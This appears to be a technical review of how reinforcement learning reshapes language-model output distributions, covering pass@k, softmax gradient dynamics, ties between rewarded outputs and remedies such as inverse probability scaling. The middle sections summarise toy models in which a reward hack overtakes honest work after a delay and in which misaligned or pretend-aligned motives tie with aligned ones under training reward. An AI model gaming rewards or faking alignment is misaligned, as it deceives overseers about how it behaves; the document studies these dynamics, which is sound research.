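The number of attempts is central to a wider debate about what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Researchers measure success over many attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

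When k is large, pass@k is sensitive to improvements on problems the model rarely solves. He et al. calculate that a 20% relative increase in a problem's success rate, p, helps pass@k most when p is around 1/k. If p is 1/512, such an increase raises pass@512 from 63% to 70% but barely changes pass@1.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained these models with GRPO, rewarding only correctness.

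The trained models were better at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at finding answers it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

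A base model given hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly without sound reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. A similar pattern appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

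Training can raise a model's average success rate and still lower its pass@k at large k. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easy problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on a hard one from 2% to 0.1%. The average success rate rises from 16% to 45%, but the average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%.

In a tabular softmax, the multiplier can't produce this decline, although the decline is often taken as evidence of rich-get-richer dynamics. If correct answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward J on a prompt is the probability of a correct answer. Small steps along the exact gradient never lower J, and pass@k rises whenever J does. Small steps along the average RLOO and GRPO updates also raise J. One correct answer may crowd out another, even as the total probability of a correct answer rises.

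Yue and colleagues tested their models on problems that weren't in the training set, so something must connect different prompts. The multiplier may still contribute indirectly. If it concentrates the policy on one common method during training, and shared parameters carry that method over to new problems, the model may lose a rare method that those problems needed. Yue and colleagues' results fit this account but don't test it.

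### Interference between problems

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* examines that link between prompts. Its experiments trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model, with eight rollouts per prompt and no penalty for diverging from the base model. Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller Qwen model's pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept declining. On Minerva, pass@1 and pass@256 diverged.

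| Model | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% | 24.0% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% | 29.4% | 66.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% | 15.8% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Across the three models and four benchmarks, success at the largest k fell in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the Llama model on Minerva and the larger Qwen model on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

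To look for interference, the study tracked the log-probability of correct answers written by the base model and found that it fell during training. This is limited evidence of interference, because the probability of those particular answers can fall while the total probability of a correct answer rises. The study also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that larger falls in the probability of correct test answers went with larger falls in pass@128. Both quantities change during training, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

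The base Qwen model sometimes solves problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning in ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while writing code was initially more accurate on Minerva. During training the model gradually stopped using code, including on Minerva, where its performance on problems suited to code dropped.

This example shows how a method learned on one set of problems can displace a better method on another. The displacement doesn't require the multiplier, though. Ordinary language earned more reward in training, so a natural gradient would also have moved the policy towards it.

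The study's bandit comparison with maximum-likelihood training isolates the effect of the multiplier. When two actions are equally correct, the policy gradient always raises the probability of the more likely one and can lower that of the other, whereas maximum likelihood tends to raise the probability of the less likely one.

In another experiment in the study, models were trained only on problems where their most likely answer was wrong, with an added penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. This raised the larger Qwen model's pass@256 on Minerva to 71.7%, above both the base model and GRPO. The choice of problems could matter, but this experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the penalty.

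### When training widens the range

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and pass@k together. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved intermediate checkpoints, and applied GRPO to them either directly or after supervised training on worked solutions.

Direct reinforcement learning on a checkpoint trained on only four billion tokens raised its pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier supervised stage, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the narrowing. They hypothesize that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions mainly refines those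 solutions, while a model without that training has to find its own.

The supervised stage can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still fell behind their base models at large k. The two studies differ in the strength of the starting model and in how far they extended k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, whereas the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often caught up only when k reached the tens or hundreds.

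A rise in pass@32 is also compatible with the multiplier. Pass@32 depends mostly on problems that the model solves about 3% of the time, and a group of 16 rollouts on such a problem has a nearly 40% chance of containing at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is 1.6%. Measuring gains or losses on those rarer successes clearly would take around a thousand attempts per problem.

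Other features of the experiment could have made the widening look larger. The base checkpoints were given eight worked examples in the prompt. The trained models were given none, but they had been rewarded for using the right format, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. With checkpoints between four and ten billion tokens, some random seeds produced no improvement, and those runs are left out of the reported results. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder, competition-style problems unless the pretraining data contained more mathematics.

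Bansal and colleagues found that drawing more rollouts per prompt didn't change the final result of direct reinforcement learning, which suggests that the number of rollouts didn't limit final accuracy in their setting. But they trained every model until it stopped improving, so the comparison doesn't show whether models with more rollouts per prompt reached their final accuracy sooner.

The length of training may also explain part of the disagreement. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* cites Liu and colleagues, who attribute the loss of range to too little reinforcement learning and overspecialized pretraining. The paper's own runs ended after 500 steps. In the bandit examples, a better output could become less likely for thousands of updates before recovering, so a decline over 500 steps could be temporary or lasting.

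## When the reward ties two outputs or prefers the unwanted one

So far, the best output has also been the one with the highest reward. But a reward usually measures only part of what a developer wants. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is much easier to maintain, and a program that cheats on the tests can outscore an honest attempt. Training may then crowd out the output the developer would have preferred, and the theorems about eventual recovery do not guarantee that it will return.

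### A lead between tied outputs

Suppose outputs 1 and 2 share the highest reward, r*, and at least one other output is worse. Outputs 1 and 2 then have the same advantage, and the log-ratio equation becomes

d/dt ln(π(1)/π(2)) = (π(1) − π(2)) · (r* − J)

The average reward J stays below r*, because a softmax never gives the worse output a probability of exactly zero. If output 1 starts ahead, both factors are positive and its lead grows. It can't lose the lead, because the ratio would first have to fall back through its starting value, and the equation makes the ratio rise as long as output 1 is ahead. Geodesic gives this proof.

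Barzdukas and colleagues, who proved the result first, used the variables v(a) = exp(−θ(a)). For tied outputs these change at the same rate, so the difference v(2) − v(1) keeps its starting value, c. This gives

π(1)/π(2) = v(2)/v(1) = 1 + c/v(1)

Since v(1) falls throughout training, the ratio rises throughout training.

The natural gradient leaves the ratio unchanged because the two rewards are equal, so the amplification comes entirely from the factor π(a). The natural gradient also maximizes the same average reward, so that objective can't be the whole cause of the loss of variety among valid outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to that objective, and proposes inverse probability scaling as a remedy.

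The table follows two outputs with a reward of 1 and a third with a reward of 0, using the rate equations and a learning rate of 0.4.

| Updates (approximate) | Leader | Runner-up | Worst output | Leader ÷ runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 57% | 19% | 24% | 3.1 |
| 110 | 89% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 9.3 |
| 340 | 94% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 18 |
| 7,200 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.02% | 84 |

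The runner-up's probability rises at first as the worst output's falls, and then drops by half, even though the runner-up receives full reward every time it is sampled. After that, the lead grows slowly because the expected reward J is nearly equal to r* and both advantages are close to zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with all the probability or only a larger share, but a short argument from their lemmas suggests that it gets all of it. The pushes sum to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. The worse outputs' logits fall without limit, so some tied output's logit must rise without limit. The leader has the highest logit, so v(1) tends to zero and 1 + c/v(1) tends to infinity. With three outputs, however, the runner-up's share shrinks only as 1/√t, so a tenfold drop takes a hundred times as long, and a training run of ordinary length can end well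 before the runner-up disappears.

A lead also grows more when the tied outputs start out rarer. When they start at 6% and 4%, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to 9.3. When they start at 48% and 32%, the ratio is also 1.5 at first, but it has reached only 2.5 by the time the worst output is down to 1.8%. Amplification should therefore be strongest for behaviour that training has to build up from almost nothing.

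Exact ties are probably unusual, but a near-tie can look like an exact tie for a long time. Suppose the runner-up in the table earns 0.01 more reward than the leader. Its probability rises from 4% to about 19%, falls to about 5%, and overtakes the leader's only after roughly 6,300 updates.

### Equal starts with different endings

With exact gradients, two outputs that earn the same reward and start equally likely stay equally likely. Geodesic simulated sampled RLOO updates from such a start, with a third output that earned less. Different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two better outputs. The mixtures varied more between runs with a high learning rate and small groups of rollouts than with a low learning rate, larger groups and more steps.

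A single group of four shows why the learning rate matters. If it contains one success and three failures, RLOO gives the successful output a push of 0.25 and its unsampled twin nothing. At a learning rate of 0.4, the successful output becomes 1.1 times as likely as its twin. At a learning rate of 4, it becomes 2.7 times as likely. On average, later updates then enlarge whichever lead chance has created. (Chance can also overturn a lead, so the theorem doesn't hold for every sampled run.)

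A group produces no update if every rollout earns full reward, so only groups with a failure can widen the lead further. When failures are rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes these updates larger. With 16 rollouts and rewards of 0 and 1, the average push on each tied output is then about 3.9 times the push under RLOO.

Geodesic uses the tie to model anything the reward ignores, such as whether a model completes a coding task while happy or while distressed. It also extends the model to motives by having the policy choose among three "cognitive patterns", each with a fixed chance of completing the task. An ineffective pattern usually fails. An aligned pattern and a misaligned one succeed equally often during training, but the misaligned one behaves differently elsewhere. Each pattern's reward is the average reward of the actions it produces, so the two successful patterns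 tie and the same equations apply.

In the simulations, the pattern that started ahead came to dominate, and only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern produced good behavior outside training. Geodesic describes the runs as indistinguishable during training, but by the rate equations they differ slightly. If the two successful patterns have 10% of the probability between them, the average reward rises about a fifth faster with a 9-to-1 split than with an even one. The speed is the same whichever pattern has the larger share, so you can't tell from a reward curve which one is winning.

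This conclusion holds only if the motives earn equal reward. A misaligned motive that occasionally spoiled the training task would earn slightly less, so training would tend to weaken it. Geodesic raises this possibility for models that only pretend to be aligned, since a motive to deceive may sometimes lead to defection. The near-tie above suggests that such a small difference could take thousands of updates to matter.

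### When cheating earns more

Geodesic also models *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. An honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. The hack always works and earns 1.0. Although the hack has the highest reward, reinforcing honest attempts may lower its probability for a while.

Exact gradients led to the hack when it and honest work started equally likely. When the hack started rarer, the policy learned honest work first. If the two together start with 10% of the probability and failure has the rest, honest work initially gains on the hack whenever the hack starts below about 4.4%.

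This protection is temporary, and how long it lasts varies greatly. The table shows how long the hack takes to become more likely than honest work, calculated from the same equations with a learning rate of 0.4. The remaining 90% of the starting probability is on failure, which has a reward of 0.

| Hack at the start | Honest work at the start | Updates until the hack leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 7% | about 160 |
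| 1% | 9% | about 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | about 700,000 |

With the starting probabilities in the last row, honest work pushes the hack's probability down to roughly 0.002% before the hack recovers. A developer could finish training in that period and see no hacking. Geodesic notes that with more updates, runs that seemed to have settled on honest work shift sharply towards the hack. Once only these two outputs matter, the hack's probability rises from 10% to 90% in about 166 updates.

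Sampling makes a favourable start less reliable. If the policy starts with a 3% chance of producing the hack and a 7% chance of producing honest work, about 9% of groups of four contain one hack and three failures. At a learning rate of 4, one such group makes the hack more likely than honest work, and the average update favours the hack from then on. Geodesic found that starts that looked safe in simulations with exact gradients, for the number of updates simulated, sometimes led to the hack when the policy sampled it early.

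The model holds the honest reward at 0.8. If training also made the policy more capable, the honest reward might approach 1.0, which would shrink the gap and lengthen the delay. If the rewards tied exactly, an early lead for honest work would become permanent under exact gradients.

Geodesic cautions that these toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way. The simulations have three outputs and a single task, and the paths depend on the softmax parameterization. Geodesic lists more outputs, other parameterizations and training on several tasks as open questions.

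### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested a related idea in real language models. They began with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small chat model, and multiple-choice science questions that each appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". In the supervised transcripts, a character called Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 of these transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time.

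The researchers then applied GRPO using only questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. Alice's share rose to nearly 100%. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The model had learned to respond as Alice, who refuses under label B. The original model had scored 0.65 on these questions, so the trained model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead selected Bob, and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same pattern.

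This is selection by reward, which doesn't require a rich-get-richer effect. Under label A, Alice earns reward and Bob earns none, so the two don't tie. They also started nearly level, so there was little initial lead to amplify. The natural gradient would have selected Alice too.

A rewarded trait can easily look neutral. In another version of the experiment, the two patterns of behaviour differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese, and the reward depended only on the final answer. After training on label B, the share of Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% under that label and from 40% to 95% under label A. Language predicted the reward because the supervised transcripts had paired Chinese reasoning with correct answers under label B and English reasoning with refusals.

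Barzdukas and colleagues ran one experiment that contains a tie, though they designed it to study training on successive years of data. The supervised transcripts mixed three patterns: 80% followed a pattern of answering questions labelled up to 2024 and refusing later ones, 15% followed the same pattern with a 2025 cutoff, and 5% with a 2026 cutoff. When GRPO used only questions labelled 2025, the 2025 and 2026 patterns both earned full reward. The 2025 pattern ended with 81% of the probability.

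If training had preserved the 3-to-1 ratio between the tied patterns, the 2025 pattern could not have exceeded 75%. The tabular softmax, starting from the proportions in the transcripts, passes through a policy with 81% on the 2025 pattern, 7% on the 2026 pattern and 12% on the 2024 pattern. The result suggests amplification, but the evidence is weak because supervised training may not have reproduced the 3-to-1 ratio exactly. If the tied patterns had started at 18% and 4%, the 2025 pattern would have reached about the same 81% without amplification.

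### Which format wins

Larger changes in style have appeared in models trained on ordinary mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of datasets of solved problems with recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on grade-school problems, mostly with PPO and a reward for correct final answers. The models came to write almost everything in one format, typically within one pass through the problems.

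The winning format was usually the one with the highest accuracy after pretraining, which again suggests selection by reward. In one 150-million-parameter model, the TinyGSM format took over even though it made up 28% of the initial solutions and the OpenMathInstruct1 format made up 62%.

When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 came to dominate and overall accuracy dropped. A common, worse output seems to have crowded out a better one, which the bandit equations allow under a narrow condition. If each format is one output with a fixed average reward, and the remaining 10% of solutions earn nothing, the more common format can become more common relative to TinyGSM only if it is at least 92% as accurate.

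Fixed rewards can't explain the result for a model with one billion parameters. Ordinary language won, even though at the start it was the least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. The bandit model leaves out any improvement in accuracy within a format during training. If accuracy can improve, the format with the most room to improve may win.

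Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers after removing duplicates. This shifted the models only mildly towards one format. Given the multiplier, we would expect a weaker shift, because removing duplicates stops a common answer from counting many times. But Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to restarting each round from the original model.

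The most nearly neutral trait in the study is the choice of quotation marks. Python accepts either single or double quotation marks around a docstring, the note that describes a piece of code, and the choice does not affect whether the program runs. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used both styles at first and settled on one during training. The choice might still be correlated with habits that do affect accuracy, since the model also became more consistent about copying the question into the docstring and leaving out comments. Because the model's parameters are shared, an update that reinforces those habits could also change the quotation marks.

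Shared parameters can also force a policy to narrow. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with small bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. From all eight random starting models, training brought validity close to 100% while entropy fell towards zero. This resembles the tie result, since all valid sequences earn the same reward. But the bigram policy closest to the intended distribution, by one standard measure, produced valid sequences only 43% of the time. Such a simple model may be able to avoid invalid sequences only by giving up most of the valid ones.

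### Random rewards and clipping

A reward assigned by coin flip favours no trait. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Across the spurious rewards they tested, the share of answers in which the model reasoned in code, without running it, rose from 65% to more than 90%.

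The tie theorem doesn't cover the growth of code reasoning under random rewards, although that growth looks like a clear case of a common trait getting more common. The theorem applies only when at least one output is worse. Under random rewards, every answer, right or wrong, has the same expected reward, so the exact gradient is zero.

Noise alone is also a poor explanation. A random reward is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it. If an output has a 65% probability, adding 1 to the logit difference raises it to 83%, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 41%. The average is 62%, slightly below the start. Individual runs could drift upwards, but a consistent rise needs some bias in the updates. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it lacks the bias that made Choshen and colleagues' translation model more concentrated under a constant reward.

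Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to GRPO's clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 50% probability can reach 60% before clipping stops further increases, while a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Clipping can therefore allow larger increases in behaviour that was already common. The effect on accuracy depends on the behaviour, and Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

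Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not explain the gains in accuracy. They trained the same Qwen model with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved with clipping switched off and could decline with it on. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the ordinary part mostly cancels out over many updates, while even a small consistent bias adds up.

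Chen and colleagues' entropy measurements are more relevant to the question of common traits. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. So clipping seems to concentrate the policy, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Their main results don't cover the frequency of code reasoning, but they leave clipping as the most plausible cause of its increase.

Chen and colleagues cite two other explanations for the accuracy gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's training data probably included MATH-500 problems, and Oertell and colleagues blame flaws in the evaluation. Contamination doesn't explain every case, since Chen and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning. Neither explanation directly accounts for the rise in code reasoning.

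Informative rewards can instead make the same trait less common. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, they shifted Qwen2.5-Math from code to ordinary language, which earned more reward. The prompts and training data differ from those in the random-reward study, but the contrast suggests that a difference in reward can outweigh whatever amplifies a common trait under random rewards.

### Testing the tie result

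A direct test could adapt the Alice and Bob experiment so that both characters answer correctly under the same label and a third character refuses. The third character is essential because without failures nothing would drive the updates. Researchers would also have to check that Alice and Bob were equally accurate before and during training, since the models in *Echo Chamber* changed formats in ways that their initial accuracy didn't predict.

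The main variable would be the starting ratio between the two characters. Geodesic proposes this kind of experiment with a trait such as calling software bugs "goblins" in the model's reasoning. Supervised training would set how often the trait appears, and the researchers would compare that frequency before and after reinforcement learning. If the model behaves like a tabular softmax, starting with 6% Alice, 4% Bob and 90% refusals should produce an Alice-to-Bob ratio of about 9 to 1 by the time 98% of answers are correct. If the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1, the multiplier isn't having its predicted effect.

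Many training runs from an even start would show how much of the outcome is due to chance. Alice's average share across runs should stay near 50%, while individual runs spread out on both sides. If Alice won nearly every run, training would be favouring some difference between the two characters, such as a name that is easier for the model to produce.

Runs with random rewards, with and without clipping, would show how much of any growth is unrelated to the tie. Making a single update per batch would remove clipping from the main experiment.

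Measuring accuracy by always taking the model's most likely token could create a false result. Barzdukas and colleagues used this method and found that it seemed to magnify small imbalances between Alice and Bob, so that a 60–40 split can look like 100–0. A test should instead record the probability of each character, or sample answers at the temperature used in training.

For traits without a name, the comparison should cover only correct answers, so that a general rise in accuracy doesn't count as a change in style. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures, in a controlled environment, how far the trained policy's distribution over correct outputs has moved from the reference policy's. A large shift would mean that the mix of correct outputs had changed, but the test would also need to check whether the outputs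 that gained probability were the ones that started out more likely.

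## Changing the weight given to rare outputs

The natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a), but it can converge to a poor output when training relies on samples. Other remedies weaken the factor, give extra reward for rare outputs, or change the objective so that rare successes count for more.

### The escort transform

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei and colleagues replace the softmax with the escort transform. It raises the size of each parameter to a fixed power p, which is at least 1, instead of exponentiating it:

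π(a) = |θ(a)|^p / Σ_b |θ(b)|^p

The gradient of the average reward then becomes

∂J/∂θ(a) = (p/‖θ‖) · sgn(θ(a)) · π(a)^(1−1/p) · (r(a) − J)

where sgn is the sign of the parameter and ‖θ‖ is the p-th root of Σ_b |θ(b)|^p. The multiplier π(a) has become π(a)^(1−1/p). For an output with a probability of 1%, the multiplier is 0.1 when p is 2 and 1 when p is 1. As p grows, it approaches the softmax's 0.01.

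The escort transform also changes how a parameter's movement affects the probabilities. Since ln π(a) equals p ln|θ(a)| minus a term shared by all outputs, the log-ratio of two outputs changes at the rate

d/dt ln(π(i)/π(j)) = (p²/‖θ‖²) · [π(i)^(1−2/p) A(i) − π(j)^(1−2/p) A(j)]

At p = 2, the probabilities drop out of the bracket, and the update follows the same law as the natural gradient but at a different speed. Above 2, a more common output can still gain on a better one. With p = 4 and the bad start of the three-output example, the more common output is five times as probable as the best one, which contributes a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This is larger than the opposing factor of 1.13 from the best output's higher advantage.

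With exact gradients and a suitable learning rate, Mei and colleagues prove that for p = 1 and for any p from 2 upwards, the shortfall after t updates is at most

9K^(1/p) / (c^(2−2/p) · t)

K is the number of outputs, and c is the best output's lowest probability during training. The softmax bound contains the factor 1/c², which is 62,500 when c is 0.4%. With p = 2 the corresponding factor is only 250, and with p = 1 it disappears. But a smaller p increases another factor, K^(1/p). For a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, p = 2 gives a better bound than p = 1 only if c is above about 0.57%.

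In a test of the escort transform on three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the softmax policy stalled near the 0.9 output, but the escort policies didn't. Policies with smaller values of p were less drawn to the 0.9 output, although the curves for p = 1 were less smooth because the transform isn't differentiable at that setting. The escort policy with p = 2 performed similarly to mirror descent, which is equivalent to the natural gradient in this setting.

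With p = 2, positive rewards and no baseline, the policy can lock in on one output, a weakness it shares with the natural gradient. Each repeated draw of that output shrinks every other parameter by a roughly constant fraction, so the probability left for the other outputs falls exponentially and the committal rate is infinite.

A pretrained language model can't simply switch transforms either, because pretraining fitted its logits to a softmax. The escort transform depends only on each logit's absolute value, so tokens with logits of −5 and 5 would become equally likely.

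### An estimator for saturated policies

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, keep the softmax and change the sampled update. They study saturated policies, which give nearly all their probability to a worse output. The usual update multiplies the score R − b by 1{y = a} − π(a), where R is the sampled reward. Their alternate estimator drops the second term, so only the sampled output's logit moves:

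Δθ(a) = η(R − b) · 1{y = a}

If the baseline b equals the average reward J, the average push under the alternate estimator is still π(a)(r(a) − J), so the multiplier π(a) remains. However, the alternate estimator changes the noise. When a policy gives one output a probability of 99.99%, drawing that output moves its logit by only 0.0001 times the score under the usual estimator, but by the full score under the alternate one. If the reward is noisy, the logit moves up and down at random until other outputs become likely enough to appear.

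Garg and colleagues tested the alternate estimator on three outputs with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The policy started with a probability of about 99.99% on one of the worthless outputs and 0.005% on the best. With the alternate estimator, the policy learned to choose the best output within 1,000 updates, while with the usual estimator or the exact gradient it learned nothing. The alternate estimator also failed when the researchers removed the noise from the rewards. Rewards from software that always gives the same verdict on the same answer lack this noise.

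A baseline that is too high can also counter the rich-get-richer dynamic, because each draw then lowers the logit of the sampled output by the full score, which spreads the probability. With a fixed baseline b above every reward, the average update moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to 1/(b − r(a)). For rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of 4, these are 18%, 27% and 55%. If the baseline is learned, it falls towards the true average reward as training continues, and the policy can then concentrate on the best output.

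Starting the baseline at +4 helped saturated policies escape in this bandit. Starting it at −4 made the alternate estimator worse than the usual one, even from a uniform policy. This is a stronger form of the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues described.

The same effect helped when a task changed during training. Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right controls halfway through training on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The learned baseline then overestimated returns, the policy's entropy jumped, and the alternate estimator recovered, but the usual estimator did not recover with the settings that had worked best before the swap. The escort transform did slightly better than the alternate estimator on MountainCar but worse on Acrobot, where a jointed arm must be swung up, and its results depended on p.

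For a single decision, the alternate estimator makes no difference in RLOO or GRPO, because the −π(a) terms already cancel within each group. If every rollout in a group produces the same output, the noisy scores also cancel, so the random walk that Garg and colleagues rely on never starts.

### Inverse probability scaling

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu propose the more radical change of dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. An outcome here is whatever the reward depends on, such as the final square on a grid, regardless of the path the policy took to it.

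The method, inverse probability scaling or IPS, replaces r(a) by r(a)/π(a) and treats the π(a) underneath as a constant when computing the gradient. The average scaled reward is then the plain sum of all rewards, S = Σ_b r(b), and the logits change at the rate

dθ(a)/dt = r(a) − π(a) · S

A very rare outcome gets a push nearly equal to its reward. The push shrinks as the outcome becomes more common and reaches zero at π(a) = r(a)/S. So if no reward is negative and at least one is positive, the policy ends with probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely, whichever was more likely at the start.

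Sinha and colleagues prove convergence by tracking the cross-entropy between the target r(a)/S and the current policy. The cross-entropy falls at a rate of S times the squared distance between the two distributions, so the policy must approach the target. Exact IPS therefore does the same thing as supervised training on outcomes drawn in proportion to their rewards.

The paper's argument that ordinary training needs this repair is weaker than the repair itself. Its abstract states that the log-ratio of two outcomes changes linearly in their reward difference, which is true of the natural gradient. If it were true of ordinary training, outcomes with equal rewards would keep their starting ratio, and the main problem the paper addresses would not arise. Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives the correct rate of change for the softmax gradient, π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j).

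Sinha and colleagues then argue that once one outcome has the largest push, it takes over irreversibly. When rewards differ, this contradicts the theorem that exact gradients always reach the best output. They wrongly assume that the leading outcome's push keeps growing with its probability. As that outcome takes over, the average reward approaches its reward, so its advantage shrinks towards zero.

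The paper is right that collapse occurs for exact ties, but the ratio diverges far more slowly than the exponential rate the paper claims. The abstract also says that collapse doesn't depend on entropy regularization, but Theorem 3.1 covers only the plain average reward, and an entropy bonus changes that objective.

### IPS in groups of rollouts

A trainer rarely knows an outcome's true probability, so IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates it as the outcome's share of the group. It divides each reward by that share or a floor ε, whichever is larger, and then runs GRPO as usual.

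Suppose 16 rollouts contain eight copies of one correct answer, two copies of another and six wrong answers. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, which is divided by that answer's share of the rollouts. The common correct answer then gets 1/0.5 = 2, the rare one gets 1/0.125 = 8, and the wrong ones get 0. Subtracting the group mean of 2 leaves the common answer with an advantage of zero, so only the rare one is reinforced.

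Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on a grid with several equally good regions, where the target distribution is known exactly. They compared it with GRPO and with FlowRL, which trains a policy to match a distribution based on the reward. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on one region, while IPS-GRPO found all four. The distance between its distribution and the target was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two. In four dimensions, the distance was only 29% lower, at 0.00037 compared with 0.00052.

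Another grid experiment had two outcomes with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but ended with nearly all its probability on the one with 35 paths, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept the two outcomes at similar frequencies.

The language-model test used Gemma 3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers. The model had to propose causal graphs, block structures or logical expressions that fitted the given observations. Any valid answer earned a reward of 1. The table shows the share of all valid answers that each trained model recovered, averaged over five runs.

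| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on the kind of problem that IPS suits best. But the comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't show which answers IPS-GRPO discovered and which it kept from the model's original outputs.

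The causal-graph result also depends heavily on group size and the floor. With groups of 4, recovery was 17.6%, barely above GRPO's 16.0%. The 43.9% came from groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2, the best of 15 combinations. At the same floor, recovery was 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues recommend moderate groups and mild clipping, but the results don't follow a clear pattern.

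In the last test, a small chemical language model was trained to design molecules that should bind to a coronavirus protein and be possible to synthesize. Within 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for REINVENT. When the synthesis could use only certain reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.80 within 5,000 evaluations, and REINVENT found 1.

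The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling, because it has no run with plain GRPO. If each molecule counts as its own outcome and a batch contains no duplicates, every molecule has the same share of the batch, so GRPO's normalization cancels the scaling. The gain would then have to come from GRPO itself.

### The price of reward-proportional outputs

A reward-proportional policy is a poor goal when the aim is to produce the best output. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, exact IPS ends at probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, for an average reward of 0.91. Ordinary training stalls on a plateau with an average reward of about 0.90 but eventually reaches 1.0.

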